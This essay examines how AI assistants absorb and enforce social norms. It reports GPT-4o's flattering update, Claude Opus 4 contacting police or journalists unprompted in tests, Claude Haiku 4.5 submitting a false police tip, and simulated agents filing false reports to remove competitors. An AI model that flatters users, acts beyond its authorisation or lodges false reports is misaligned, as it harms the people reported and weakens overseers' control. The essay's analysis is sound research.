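Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that explains how Claude should act and why, but this doesn't guarantee that Claude will act that way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. They also found that training on documents about the constitution helped. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts.

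User approval also shapes assistants. Companies commonly train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. But when they used one of Anthropic's preference-predicting models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Anthropic had trained that model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, yet it neither rewarded disempowering answers much nor discouraged them.

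Training on approval makes an assistant responsive to the person asking. If the assistant dismisses a friend's rebuke of that person, the friend never gets to rate the answer. When neighbours judge a quarrel, by contrast, both parties can complain about the verdict.

Users have little control over the documents that guide assistants' answers, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some of its wording. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. It can also rewrite the document at any time. Its assistants may then start giving millions of people different verdicts on the same behaviour, even if nobody's opinion of that behaviour has changed.

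### When the assistant does the punishing

Assistants can also impose sanctions themselves. The mildest is refusing a request, such as one for a message humiliating a former partner. The user can write the message without help, so the refusal is a minor penalty, but it expresses disapproval. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users, mainly as a precaution in case the models have interests of their own. Users could start another chat immediately.

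*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a sanction as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, so both of these are sanctions. Leibo and colleagues hold that a norm among strangers exists when a widely shared convention of such sanctions encourages or discourages a behaviour. They consider systems in which people and AI sanction each other, and systems in which only one sanctions the other. If a few companies' assistants all disapprove of the same thing, their reactions could begin to resemble such a convention, though no community would have adopted it.

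Whether people should accept that depends on legitimacy. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts, even though their members never come to share the same goals. They are therefore wary of aligning AI with a single set of values, since one group may impose its own on everyone else. They also argue that humans ultimately decide whether an AI has behaved appropriately and whether to recognise it as a member of the community. People may obey a pointless rule from ChatGPT as readily as one from a person, but obeying it in a game with small stakes doesn't show that they accept ChatGPT's right to punish them.

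Several AI agents together can at least make people feel watched. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a children's charity with five AI agents that urged them to donate. When the agents' profiles resembled the participant's in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04, and one participant said, "I felt pressured, honestly". Only 29 people took part, so this is only weak evidence that a company could manufacture peer pressure.

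Reporting someone to the authorities is much more serious than judging their conduct. OpenAI said in 2025 that human reviewers examine chats in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and may contact the police if they judge the threat to be imminent. In tests before its release that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often contacted journalists or the police on its own when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and an instruction to take initiative. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to basically rule out such unauthorised reports for now, partly because Claude's judgement isn't good enough.

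An incident six months later supports that caution. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". Claude doesn't face the prosecution or the contempt of neighbours that a person risks by lying to the police, so the deterrent has to work on Anthropic, which suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

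### Agents that learn from people's reactions

Some researchers think AI should take more part in enforcing norms, provided that it learns them from people. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Law without the State*, has developed such a proposal with colleagues. The proposal mainly concerns agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as running a small business, with little supervision. No developer can list in advance every norm an agent will encounter, so the agent needs "normative competence", the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them and adjust what it does next.

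Hadfield and colleagues want agents to be compliant as well as competent, because a competent agent could learn which breaches nobody notices. They would measure compliance by how many more punishable acts, including unpunished ones, an agent commits than the community's norms would lead one to expect. They also want agents to join in enforcement, for example by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. If agents traded with such firms, human traders would have less reason to obey the courts.

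An AI agent that chooses suppliers for a shop might receive a message from a local politician urging it to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a retailers' association could set up a body to write a rule against giving in to such pressure, publish worked examples and answer agents' questions about hard cases. Citizens' assemblies or juries could do the same for a city. AI companies wouldn't choose the members of any of these groups. A jury might decide a case directly, or software might predict what a jury would decide, as long as real juries regularly checked the predictions.

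This would give people more direct control over changes to the rules than a company's document does. Its weak point is learning from sanctions. Suppose 80% of the traders who see a certain breach refuse to deal with the offender, and nine in ten traders are AI agents. People then stop minding the breach, and human traders stop reacting to it. If the agents carry on as before, 72% of all traders still punish the offender. An agent that learns from the overall rate would conclude that the norm still had support, even though no human supported it any longer. Agents could avoid this mistake by counting only human reactions, but they would have to know which traders were human, and people would have to keep reacting in public often enough for agents to learn from them.

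Agents that enforce norms reliably would also weaken a check on bad rules, which is people's reluctance to enforce them. French officers kept duelling partly because hardly anyone would report a duel, but an agent that always reported breaches would report duels too. Hadfield and colleagues do say that an agent needs to be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accident, and they value citizens' refusal to go along with unlawful orders. An agent would still have to know when its owner wanted it to refuse.

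In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when agents enforce norms on each other. They simulated agents competing to market products, answer users' requests and catch fish from a shared lake. Half of the agents were well-behaved. In one version, the other half had been trained on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first one report was enough to remove the accused.

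The badly trained agents broke more rules, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents mostly reported truthfully, apparently because anyone who overfished left less for them. Self-interest can make a reporter honest when the breach hurts the reporter, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, but it encourages lies when the reporter profits from removing any rival.

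Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems that recorded each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. Their best version was as effective as the original at removing bad agents and removed half as many well-behaved ones. Ostrom's design principles also include penalties that grow with repetition, but the villagers in her successful cases could usually help change the rules, and the simulated agents couldn't. The researchers adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's terms and a United Nations code on fishing, and another language model decided what counted as a breach. The system could enforce rules written by a citizens' assembly just as well as rules written by a company, and it can't detect when the people affected want a rule to change.
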